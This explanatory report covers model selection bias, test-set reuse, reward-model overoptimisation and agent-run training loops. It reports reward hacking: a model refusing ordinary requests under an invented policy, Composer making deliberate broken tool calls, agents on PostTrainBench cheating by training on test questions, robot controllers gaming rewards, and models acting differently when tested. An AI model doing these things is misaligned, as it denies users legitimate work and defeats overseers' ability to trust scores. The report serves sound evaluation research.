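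That margin has to allow for selection. The traditional method makes every candidate's interval wide enough that all 1,000 are likely to be correct at once, including the winner's. In the example, this would widen the margin from 4 points either way to about 8.3.

The method in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) narrows the margin by concentrating the allowance for error on candidates that could plausibly have won. If 20 candidates were close and the other 980 were far behind, the margin would be about 6.2 points. If one candidate were far ahead of the rest, the margin would approach the ordinary 4 points. The method works even when candidates' errors are related in unknown ways, so a team can use it for checkpoints scored on the same questions.

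A team that wants to know which candidates could be best, rather than how good the winner is, can use a confidence set. This requires no extra testing, but it may not narrow the choice much. In the example with independent errors, the team could rule out only candidates that trailed the winner by about 10 points or more, and the set would typically contain more than 800 of the 1,000 candidates. Testing every candidate on the same questions would make the set smaller.

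The team can then choose from the set using something other than the noisy score, such as running cost or results on a different test. Agaram's 2-point margin works similarly, although its developers set it by hand.

### Reusing a test set

Reusing a held-out set can produce larger errors when developers use its scores to decide what to build next. If they fix all the candidates in advance, the largest error grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates. If new candidates depend on earlier scores, it can grow with the square root of the number of candidates, because developers can combine many choices that each raised the score slightly by chance.

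Blum and Hardt illustrate this error with an attack on a competition leaderboard. A contestant submits random yes/no answers many times, keeps the submissions that scored at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each question. Each kept submission agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 4,000 questions and 1,000 random submissions, the final entry would score about 61%, compared with about 52.6% for the best single submission. Both would score 50% on new questions.

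Ordinary model development can have the same result without any intention to cheat. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples with random labels, so no model could truly exceed 50% accuracy. They selected 500 variables that seemed related to the labels in both sets, then combined them into one model. It scored over 63% on the held-out set, with a standard error of only half a point. A team that ignored the held-out set's earlier use in selecting variables would have thought the result was conclusive.

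Their remedy, Thresholdout, puts software between developers and the held-out set. When a model's training and held-out scores are close, the software reports only that they are close. When they differ by more than a threshold, it returns a deliberately noisy estimate and counts that answer toward a fixed limit. Developers can make a huge number of checks as long as few of them reveal overfitting. Thresholdout prevented the false result in the experiment, but the reported accuracy could be off by up to 4 points, which is too imprecise for choosing between checkpoints that differ by 1 point.

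Blum and Hardt's Ladder reveals a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best, so the contestant can't see the small fluctuations that the attack needs. A practical version sets the margin at one standard error of the paired difference, so the margin adjusts to how similar the two submissions are.

Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating competition through the Ladder. The rankings barely changed, partly because contestants had not overfitted much. The researchers suggest that reuse does little harm when people check only whether a new model clearly beats the old one, because they are then unknowingly following the Ladder's rule. This protection does not extend to a developer who studies every small rise and fall in the score.

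The guarantee also requires a lot of test data and applies to one contestant at a time. Halving the guaranteed error takes roughly eight times as much data. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount needed for its guarantee also grows in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant holds. By the same reasoning, a company whose ten teams each track their own best score and share what they learn would need about ten times as much test data as a company with one team.

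## What happens when models are optimised against their evaluator

Testing the selected model on fresh questions removes selection bias, because its luck on the first set doesn't carry over, but it doesn't correct faults in the evaluator. A judge that overrates long answers will overrate them on new questions too, and a model trained on its scores will learn to write longer answers. Researchers call this reward hacking. It leads to overoptimisation, where a higher score no longer indicates better quality and may indicate worse.

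Random error can't normally produce that decline. Under the shrinkage formula, a candidate with a higher measured score should still be better on average, but by less than the difference in scores. If scores keep rising while true quality falls, training or selection is probably exploiting a systematic fault in the evaluator.

### How true reward rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this decline at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have been very expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people and called its scores the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the team trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO. The gold reward rose at first and later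 fell, while the proxy's reward kept rising.

The team measured the amount of optimisation by how far the model's responses had moved from those of the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised model π and the starting model π₀ is

KL = average, over responses y written by π, of log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the optimised model from the starting model is zero if the two give every response the same probability. If the optimised model writes only responses from a group that the starting model produced 1% of the time, in the same relative proportions as before, the divergence is log 100, or 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). For best-of-n sampling, it is about log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing the best of 1,000 responses gives 5.9 nats.

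With d = √KL, these curves fitted the gain in gold reward:

best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

α sets how quickly gold reward rises at first and β how strongly the proxy's faults pull it down. Both depend on the proxy. Setting the slope to zero puts the best-of-n peak at d = α / 2β and the reinforcement learning peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n sampling would give:

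| Responses to choose from | KL (nats) | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 22,000 | 9.0 | 0.75 |

In this example, generating 22,000 responses and choosing the best is worse than choosing from 10.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data led to higher gold reward, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Reinforcement learning needed much more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a divergence safe for one method may be too much or too little for the other.

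The researchers attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may learn to reward length itself and keep doing so long after extra length has stopped helping. The experiment can't measure how far the gold model's own preferences differ from people's, which could also cause overoptimisation.

The same thing happens without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) used DPO and two similar methods to train models to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4 judged the summaries. Quality again rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting point. When the settings allowed them to move far, most runs peaked within the first quarter of the data. Training loss was a poor guide to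 the best checkpoint.

### How much improvement the preference data can support

More preference data should let a developer optimise further before quality falls. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, calculate how much further. Their model, developed at MIT, has a large collection of possible responses whose true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A fraction p of the responses are suitable for any given prompt. If a developer has M preference comparisons and allows a divergence of K from the starting model, the average gain in true reward can't exceed

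σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The bound has two parts because either the divergence or the data can be the limiting factor. Moving K nats from the starting model is roughly like choosing the best of e^K responses. The expected maximum of n draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ is at most σ√(2 log n) above the mean, and substituting n = e^K gives σ√(2K).

The data sets the other limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which on average no more than 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons provide no information about the remaining responses, so choosing one of those is no better than choosing at random. However hard the developer optimises, they are effectively picking from about 2pM responses.

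Suppose a developer has 10,000 comparisons and p is 1%, so that up to 200 of the compared responses suit a typical prompt. The data limit is then log 201, or 5.3 nats. A divergence of 2 nats caps the gain at 2σ, and a divergence of 5.3 nats raises the cap to 3.3σ, where it stays however much more divergence is allowed. Collecting 100,000 comparisons would raise this maximum to 3.9σ, an increase of about 20% for ten times as much data.

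The bound levels off, whereas Gao and colleagues' curves rise and then fall. The bound describes the best possible use of the data, and a real reward model can do much worse. The reward model still scores responses that its training data provides little information about, and further optimisation produces more of the ones it overrates.

To test the relationship with M, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion weights as the gold model and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they tried best-of-N sampling with N up to 8,192 and recorded the highest gold reward. For the smallest proxies, a curve based on √(log M) fitted these rewards with an R² of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit, compared with 0.803 for a curve based on √M and 0.571 for a straight line in M.

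The √(log M) curve had an R² between 0.947 and 0.992 across all the team's tests, including those with noisy preference labels and an approximation to reinforcement learning. A curve based on log M without the square root fitted nearly as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxies with noisy labels. The evidence that returns diminish sharply is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. The team also increased M by adding prompts, so some of the benefit may have come from more varied prompts rather than more comparisons.

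This is difficult to apply in practice because p is unknown. The researchers used the gold model to find each proxy's peak, but a developer would need human ratings or another trusted evaluator. They have not yet tested the relationship with human preferences or by training a language model with reinforcement learning.

The theory also assumes that the developer chooses the comparisons without knowing anything about the rewards. In its weekly rounds for Llama 2-Chat, Meta instead collected new preferences on the latest model's responses. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, adds β × d × log k to the final gold reward. They assumed, but did not test, that α and β stay the same in every round.

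### What models learn from a judge's rewards

LLM judges have the same problem, and letting them reason before scoring doesn't solve it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at Meta that used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores from 0 to 9. Some of these smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others were also trained on the gold judge's reasoning and wrote out their own before scoring. The researchers then used the smaller judges' scores as the reward for training three small language models.

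The results with judges that didn't reason resembled Gao and colleagues' curves. Most of the trained models eventually got the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, but their gold scores rose and then fell. Neither a larger judge nor a penalty on KL divergence prevented the fall, though the larger judge delayed it.

With the reasoning judges, gold scores kept rising even though a version of Llama-3.1-8B had learned to refuse ordinary requests. Asked for a 350-word essay about habits that lead to success, it said that platform policy forbade writing essays. It then marked the response as finished, added a note praising its own refusal, and made up a policy banning exactly what the user had asked for. The researchers read over 100 responses and found the same strategy throughout.

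The gold judge kept approving these refusals even after the team rewrote its instructions to warn about them. GPT-4.1, which was not used in training, also rated them highly. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard, a benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, the model scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. It scored only 39.1% on the hard prompts section. Another Llama model, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. It invented extra requirements for the task, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's own, which made the opposing response look incomplete.

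The models trained from Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B did not score as well on Arena-Hard, so this outcome isn't inevitable. Newer judges may also be harder to fool than GPT-4.1, which dates from 2025.

Tests on ordinary responses did not reveal the judges' weaknesses. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the gold judge, the largest judge without reasoning scored 87.8 and the smaller reasoning judge behind the false refusals scored 85.9. The test responses were written before anyone had trained a model against the judges, so they included few of the kinds of responses that training later produced.

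To predict which of the judge's faults training will exploit first, a developer also needs to know how often the model's answers trigger each one. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiply how often the starting model produces each kind of worthless answer by how often the judge accepts it. If the judge accepts one kind 90% of the time but the model writes it once in 100,000 responses, it will earn a reward about once in 111,000 responses. Training is much more likely to reinforce a kind that the judge accepts 60% of the time and the model writes once in 100 responses, because it will earn a reward about once in 167.

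In 12 runs where a small mathematics model learned to exploit its judge, the product correctly identified the first fault every time, while the judge's acceptance rate alone did so in six. The researchers had first fine-tuned the model to produce these worthless answers more often, because it almost never wrote them otherwise. In control runs without this fine-tuning, the model did not learn to exploit the judge within 300 training steps.

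### Two cases at Cursor

Faults in the reward can also come from the software around the evaluator. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases that arose while Cursor was training Composer on its users' behaviour.

Cursor's Composer model edits code by calling tools, for instance to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first left examples with invalid tool calls out of the training data, so a broken call could never receive a negative reward. Composer learned to make broken calls on purpose when it was likely to fail. Suppose a success earns +1, a failure −1, and a discarded example 0. On a task that Composer completes 20% of the time, a real attempt earns −0.6 on average, which is worse than the 0 from a broken call. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data and giving them negative rewards.

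In the other case, Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, which are useful when a request is ambiguous. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so it could lose reward for a bad edit but not for code it hadn't written. The reward never began to favour editing again, however many questions Composer asked, and its editing rate would have dropped steeply without a correction. Cursor changed the reward to keep the rate stable.

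Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real use makes reward hacking more likely but also easier to catch, because users who are trying to get work done will complain. This is plausible for broken tool calls but less reassuring when users like the behaviour at first, as they did when an update made GPT-4o flatter them.

### Choosing a checkpoint with its own training judge

Choosing among finished checkpoints puts much less pressure on an evaluator than training does. A team with 1,000 checkpoints can only select a behaviour that one of them already has. In reinforcement learning, rewards change the weights, and the changed model then writes the next responses, so a trick that appears by chance in a few responses can become the model's normal way of answering. Even the fairly short runs by Lyu and colleagues each scored 76,800 responses. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, gold scores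 began to climb rapidly only after 700 to 1,000 steps.

A team loses this advantage if it chooses between checkpoints using the same evaluator it used to train them. Training pushes the model towards whatever that evaluator overrates, usually further with every step. The evaluator's errors therefore favour later checkpoints, and it may rank them first even after quality has fallen.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports this in four training runs at Scale AI, an AI data company. During training, a judge scored medical and science answers against a list of criteria, and a panel of three stronger models graded the same answers separately. In every run, the training judge's score was highest at the last checkpoint or within one evaluation of it. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the panel's score peaked around the middle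 of training, so choosing a checkpoint by the training score would have missed the better ones.

Among the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied since the previous evaluation, the share rejected by all three panel members rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With gpt-oss-120b as the training judge, this share stayed between 15% and 28%, and the training and panel scores rose together. A stronger judge reduces the problem considerably, though the panel still rejected many of its new approvals.

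New questions can show whether a checkpoint has memorised answers, but if the training judge grades the responses, they can't show whether the checkpoint has learned to produce what that judge overrates. *PragReST* used its training judge to grade responses to new questions when choosing its final checkpoint.

### Separate evaluators

The most direct remedy is to choose checkpoints with a different evaluator. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and checked them every 20 steps with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet cost 20 times as much per token, which made it too expensive for scoring every training response but affordable for occasional checks. On medical questions, the score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept climbing to 72%.

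One judge may be stricter than the other, so the 41-point gap between those two scores is not itself evidence of reward hacking. But a constant difference in strictness can't make one judge's scores fall while the other's rise, so checking both judges' scores at regular intervals is much more informative than comparing them once at the end.

The second evaluator should also use different criteria. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) treats the training rubric's score as uninformative, because training is bound to raise it. It instead uses two judges from other model families, which rate the answers without seeing the rubric.

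Mahmoud and colleagues compared a medical model trained with the stronger judge to the model it started from, and found that the preferred model depended on whether the evaluators used the rubric. With the rubric, their panel of three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without it, the same judges preferred the original on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight went to things an answer should include, so the trained model wrote longer, more complete answers that were also less accurate and less relevant.

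A separate evaluator can still miss the errors that the training judge misses, as GPT-4.1 did with the false refusals. It also stops being independent if developers keep changing the training recipe to raise its score. A cautious team could use one evaluator for training, a second for choosing the checkpoint, and human readers for a sample of the chosen model's responses. This approach still depends on the model behaving the same way in tests as in ordinary use, but some models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

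### Ensembles and early stopping

An ensemble combines several evaluators, so a bad response gets a high reward only if more than one of them overrates it. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews experiments in which ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because every member overrated some of the same bad responses. Ensembles of reward models built from separately pretrained language models worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. A team that fine-tunes five copies of one model may therefore get much less protection than it expects.

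Yang and colleagues tried a way to vary the reward that took fewer resources: leaving out a random 30% or 50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so the model couldn't rely on satisfying the same ones every time. The table shows the second judge's scores for their largest model, which had 8 billion weights.

| Questions | Criteria left out | Peak score (%) | Average over steps 400–600 (%) |
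|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medical | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

The method made the decline smaller, but stopping at the right time mattered more. On science questions, the ordinary run at its peak was 10 points better than the late checkpoints from the run with varied criteria. (Each peak is the best of about 30 readings, so luck probably raises it slightly.)

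Early stopping takes almost no extra work if checkpoints are already saved, but the developer has to know where gold reward peaked. A KL penalty doesn't remove that need. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it had the same effect on gold reward as stopping earlier, and the developer still had to choose its strength.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no second judge. They show the model the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how likely it is to write the same answers without the rubric. In their runs, this likelihood peaked within 100 training steps of the panel's highest score. They ran each setup only once, so the signal needs more testing. It also shows only when the model has stopped learning the rubric, and can't detect a rubric that rewards the wrong things.

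Stopping at the peak also works only if the second evaluator's score falls. In Liu and colleagues' runs with reasoning judges, the gold score was still rising as the false refusals became dominant, so a team following this rule would have kept training.

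## Search loops that keep or discard candidates without a person

A search loop uses each result to decide what to train next, whereas a rule that picks among finished checkpoints runs once. Software proposes a change to the training recipe, trains a model with it, scores the model, keeps or discards it, and starts again from whatever it kept. Cursor's five-hour cycle is one such loop. A loop can try far more changes than a team could review, but a bad choice affects everything trained afterwards.

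### Population-based training

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, described an influential early version at DeepMind. They trained between 10 and 80 copies of a neural network side by side, each with its own settings, such as the learning rate. With ten members, one cycle goes like this:

1. Each member trains for a fixed number of steps using its own settings.
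2. The software scores and ranks the members.
3. Each of the bottom two discards its weights and copies the weights and settings of one of the top two, chosen at random.
4. The software multiplies each copied setting by 1.2 or 0.8, again at random.
5. All ten members resume training.

Suppose the ninth-ranked member has a learning rate of 0.0010 and copies a stronger member whose rate is 0.0004. It continues training from the copied weights with a rate of either 0.00048 or 0.00032, and its old weights are discarded. The stronger member continues training as before.

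In another version, a member copies a randomly chosen rival only if the rival's last ten rewards are significantly better than its own in a statistical test. This makes a single lucky score less likely to spread through the population.

The team used the version with the statistical test to train 32 English-to-German translation models. Each model trained for 400,000 steps and could copy another every 2,000 steps, or about 200 times. Models were scored on how much their output overlapped with reference translations. On the validation set that guided the copying, the best model scored 24.23 and a carefully hand-tuned one scored 23.71, a lead of 0.52 points. On a separate test set, the lead was 0.35 points. Selection bias would produce a drop like this, although a difference this small could have other causes.

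Variation, copying and selection were automatic, but people had chosen which settings could change, their starting values, the multipliers, the number of members, how often to compare members, the score and when to end training. Some of these choices depended on the task. For image generators, the team multiplied settings by 2 or 0.5 instead.

The method can also favour short-term gains. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) points out that good hand-tuned schedules often keep the learning rate high for much of training before lowering it. Lowering it early can improve a member's score immediately, so other members copy the change even if it makes the final model worse. The translation result shows that this doesn't always happen.

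### Agents that run the training

Population-based training can change only the settings that people have listed. An agent (a language model that runs commands and acts on the results) can also rewrite the training data and code. *Athanor* (2026) records an example from an agent's twelfth hour of work. A program woke the agent when the scores for a new checkpoint were ready. The agent compared the checkpoint's answers with those from before training, read the training software's code, and wrote a new procedure for generating practice answers. The procedure generated some answers greedily, always taking the most probable next token, because five of the six test tasks used greedy answers and the model's greedy answers tended to get stuck in loops.

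In *ImproveAnyTask* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an agent repeats a fixed sequence of steps. It scores the current model on validation questions, reads the failures, and picks one problem to fix. It then compares published methods for fixing that problem, prepares training data, tries a short training run, and trains the full model. If the new model's validation score is no higher than the old model's, the next round starts from the old model.

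The researchers tested the system on 11 tasks, including mathematics, coding and tool use, with two versions of a 4-billion-parameter model. Each run had the equivalent of eight Nvidia H20 processors and ended after 24 hours or three rounds. The rule then selected the trained candidate with the highest validation score. The researchers compared the system with two general coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, which had the same resources but no fixed sequence. The table shows average scores on held-out test questions over two runs per task.

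| System | Base model (%) | Instruct model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.1 | 47.0 |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 39.9 | 49.4 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 40.9 | 50.9 |
| ImproveAnyTask with Opus 4.8 | 52.4 | 58.9 |

These are large gains, and the held-out questions keep selection bias from inflating them. But the rule excluded the original model from the final selection, so a run had to return a trained candidate even if training had made the model worse. The Instruct model got worse in 7 of its 33 results across all three systems. Codex, for example, lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score from 58.7% to 53.4%. Keeping the original as the default, as the Soofi S team did with its merges, could have prevented some of these declines.

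Yao and colleagues used about 15% of each benchmark for validation, which was only 5 questions from the AIME mathematics competition and 14 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. The final base models completed 12% of the Terminal-Bench test tasks on average. A model with that success rate has about a one in six chance of completing none of the 14 validation tasks, so the loop could easily discard it.

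Peng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VibeTraining-Bench*, gave agents more freedom. Six agents each tried to improve the same 9-billion-parameter model on five tasks. They could change the training data and code. On two tasks they could also change the harness, the software that passes tasks to the model and runs its commands. They had eight Nvidia A100 processors and 16 or 24 hours per task. Each agent used validation results, but no set formula, to pick its own final candidate, which a separate grader scored once on hidden test tasks.

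| System | SWE-bench Verified (%) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (%) | Average of five tasks (%) | Hours used, out of 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.9 | 8.9 | 22.7 | – |
| Kimi K3 | 51.7 | 22.4 | 38.3 | 73.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.7 | 13.5 | 37.1 | 85.9 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 48.0 | 17.9 | 35.6 | 81.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.4 | 13.5 | 34.2 | 87.0 |
| GLM 5.2 | 40.6 | 10.1 | 31.4 | 56.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.9 | 8.9 | 31.0 | 64.0 |
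| Developer's own tuned version | 55.4 | 20.2 | 47.3 | – |

The developer's tuned version is a single general-purpose model, while the agents trained a separate candidate for each task, so matching the developer's model on one benchmark is easier than building it. Each agent had only one run per task, so the ranking of the agents is uncertain.

### Decisions that depend on a few tasks

The published record of DeepSeek V4 Pro's run on Terminal-Bench shows how small the deciding differences can be. The agent scored its candidates on 50 validation tasks from a related benchmark:

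| Candidate | Tasks completed, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| First model, trained on 9,000 demonstrations | 10 |
| Second model, trained on 16,000 demonstrations | 10 |
| Merge of 25% first model and 75% second | 12 |
| Equal average of three checkpoints | 10 |
| Merge of 30% first model and 70% second | 5 |

The agent selected the 25/75 merge, which completed only two more tasks than three of the others. A model that completes 20% of such tasks in the long run will typically vary by almost three tasks from one set of 50 to another. The 30/70 merge is nearly the same model as the winner but completed fewer than half as many tasks, a gap of seven. That gap might be real, but if the two merges were equally good, chance could still produce a gap that large up to about 8% of the time, and comparing several candidates makes such a gap more likely to appear.

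In Kimi K3's run on SWE-bench Verified, the agent also chose a model based on a lead that could easily be chance. It picked a model that solved 63 of 150 validation tasks over one that solved 60. The chosen model solved 20 tasks that the other failed, and failed 17 that the other solved. GLM 5.2's agent added instructions to the harness without changing the model's weights. The number of solved tasks stayed at 52, but 15 of them were different.

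A large gap in validation scores can reliably reveal a broken training run, even when the scores can't separate two good models. GPT-5.6 Sol's agent meant to continue training from an earlier checkpoint, but a wrong file path made the software start from random weights, and the resulting model completed 0 of 50 tasks. The agent found the mistake and retrained with the correct path, and the new model completed 12.

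The agent with the highest validation score did not reliably score highest on the hidden test. GPT-6 Astra had the highest validation score on three of the five tasks and tied for the highest on another, but it came first on only one hidden test. On Terminal-Bench, it completed 13 validation tasks to Kimi K3's 12, but scored 13.5% on the hidden test, compared with 22.4% for Kimi K3. Noise is not the only explanation, since the validation and test tasks came from different benchmarks. Any developer would face the same difficulty if the available tests differed from the work users wanted done.

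### Cheating and strange behaviour

An agent that controls the training can also raise a score without improving the model. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happened on PostTrainBench, an earlier benchmark for agents that train models. Some agents built training data around the test questions, and some submitted a model that its developer had already tuned instead of training the one they were assigned. A gate that checks only the score would keep such candidates. For this reason, Peng and colleagues hid the test tasks, ran the grader in a separate environment, and restricted the agents' internet access.

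Using another language model to look for cheating helps only partly. Li and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, collected 169 records of research runs that contained cheating and asked models to identify the commands responsible. The typical record had 264 commands, only one of which was part of the cheating. The best model, Claude Opus 5, had an average F1 score of 0.65 out of 1. The researchers had inserted the cheating into 128 of the records, which were originally honest, and real cheating may be easier or harder to find.

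A candidate can also get a high score legitimately while behaving in ways nobody wanted. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from researchers at Anthropic, its fellows programme and the University of Edinburgh, studies loops in which a language model writes reward functions for simulated robots. In one example, the language model wrote eight functions, and the software trained a controller with each. The best controller pressed a button 89% of the time, and the worst never did. The loop kept the best controller's function and returned it to the language model to revise.

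Two of the researchers then watched recordings of trained controllers. Of 67 controllers for simulated humanoids learning to walk or crawl, nine had earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward. The two researchers judged all nine unnatural, and some flailed frantically. On another benchmark, a controller for scratching a patient's itch scored well but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. People can't easily see force in a video, so someone watching the recordings could miss such failures. The two researchers' judgments of whether a task was complete correlated with the benchmark score at only 0.36 on the patient-care tasks, compared with 0.78 on simpler tasks such as pressing buttons.

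These are small studies by the laboratories' own researchers, and robot controllers are much simpler than language models. The studies still address whether people would want to keep a trained model that scores higher, which these loops have to determine.

### A loop that pauses for a person

Li and colleagues also describe a loop that can wait for human advice. In this loop, an agent writes a benchmark for testing other agents and revises it over ten rounds, trying to make it harder without making it unfair. The loop keeps or discards versions of the benchmark much as other loops keep or discard trained models.

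In each round, software first runs the agent's own reference solution, which must score at least 0.9 to show that the tasks are solvable. Other models then attempt the tasks, and five LLM judges each give a pass or fail verdict on one question:

- Does the benchmark measure the ability it claims to measure?
- Are its tasks, answers and scoring correct?
- Could a better agent solve it with the material provided?
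- Would progress on it be useful?
- Is it credible overall?

A version is eligible only if all five of the judges' verdicts are positive. The next round starts from the eligible version on which a designated model scored lowest, because the aim is to produce difficult tasks. In one run, the fifth version had the lowest score so far, 47.4, and would have been kept on score alone, but a judge ruled that its tasks were not feasible. The loop went back to the third version and reached 43.5 in the eighth round, with all five verdicts positive.

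In one setting, the loop stops between rounds and prepares a review packet for a human operator. The packet contains the score for each task, counts of the solvers' actions and tool calls, the grading criteria they missed, the judges' verdicts, and links to the full records and answers. No model runs while the loop waits. The operator writes advice on what the agent should do next, and the agent reads it along with the earlier results. The selection rule, not the operator, still chooses the version.

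The researchers tested this on a benchmark about fixing bugs that quietly make training worse. After five rounds, the main solver still scored above 92, so they split the run into two copies. One continued without human input, while the other received three human instructions: make the jobs last several hours, use complete source files instead of excerpts, and grade a repair by how the code behaves. The main solver scored 88.1 on the best version of the benchmark from the first copy and 64.2 on the best from the second. A model that had played no part in the loop scored 83.8 and 48.8 on the same versions.

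Advice before the first round also helped, but only if it was specific. The table shows scores on a benchmark about whether authors' replies resolve reviewers' criticisms. Lower scores mean harder tasks.

| Human advice before the run | Main solver | Model outside the loop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 80 |
| One sentence of intent | 84.4 | 81 |
| Detailed instructions and selected sources | 43.5 | 39.1 |

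The run without advice chose its own topic, so the comparison in the first row is not entirely fair. The last row combines two kinds of help. The split run is better evidence because both copies shared their first five rounds, but it was done only once and each version had only ten tasks. The same Meta model, Muse Spark 1.1, wrote the benchmarks, served as the main solver, graded the answers and supplied all five verdicts. Human advice made the benchmarks harder, but the evidence that they were also good depends mostly on one model's judgment of its own work.

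### What people still decide

People set the objective in all these loops. A request to ImproveAnyTask can be as short as "Autonomously optimize the model for MMLU-Pro," which doesn't mention the other abilities the model should keep. Yao and colleagues did not systematically measure whether training for one task damaged other abilities, and the selection rule could not have rejected a candidate for such damage.

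People also choose the tests, which affects how much each decision depends on luck. Moving ten more AIME questions into the validation set would have tripled it, but left only 15 of the 25 test questions for measuring the result. At Meta, an agent wrote the tests, but people still wrote the five criteria that the judges applied.

The time budget can matter as much as the selection rule. Yao and colleagues extended one run, which trained models to follow precise instructions, from 24 hours to 100. The test score was 74.5% after the second candidate, when the normal budget would have ended. The third candidate got one more of the 459 test prompts right. The fourth was worse, so the loop discarded it and trained the fifth from the third. The seventh reached 85.2%, and the eighth fell to 83.0%. A person who had stopped the run at the fourth candidate would have concluded that the method could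 not raise the score any further.

Agents have begun to share the decision about when to stop a search. In VibeTraining-Bench, people set the time limit but an agent could end its run early, and GLM 5.2 used only 57 of its 96 hours. Scores can also influence when people stop a search. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tried 24 combinations of methods on four robot tasks and stopped when the last one beat an existing method by a clear margin. Stopping on a good result makes a lucky winner more likely, so the paper also compared the winner with other methods on tasks not used in the search, where it still ranked above the method it was built from.

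## Who signs off a release, and on what evidence

Software can run an entire search over candidate models, but at the large laboratories people still decide whether to release a model. By the time they decide, earlier tests have usually narrowed the candidates to one, and they rely mainly on reports about it.

### OpenAI's route from test to approval

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the company's rules for models that could cause severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The rules cover capabilities in biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, with two thresholds for each. If a model significantly increases an existing risk, it reaches the High threshold, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before deploying it. The Critical threshold is for models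 that create a new kind of threat, and these require safeguards during development.

A decision goes through these steps:

1. Software runs a set of automated tests, which OpenAI calls scalable evaluations. For each test, OpenAI sets in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold.
2. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company.
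3. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it wants more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as attacks on the model by human experts, laboratory studies or tests by an outside organisation.
4. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on the protections, how well they work and what risk remains. The group then recommends deployment, asks for more tests, or recommends stronger protections or a different kind of release.
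5. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision.
6. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

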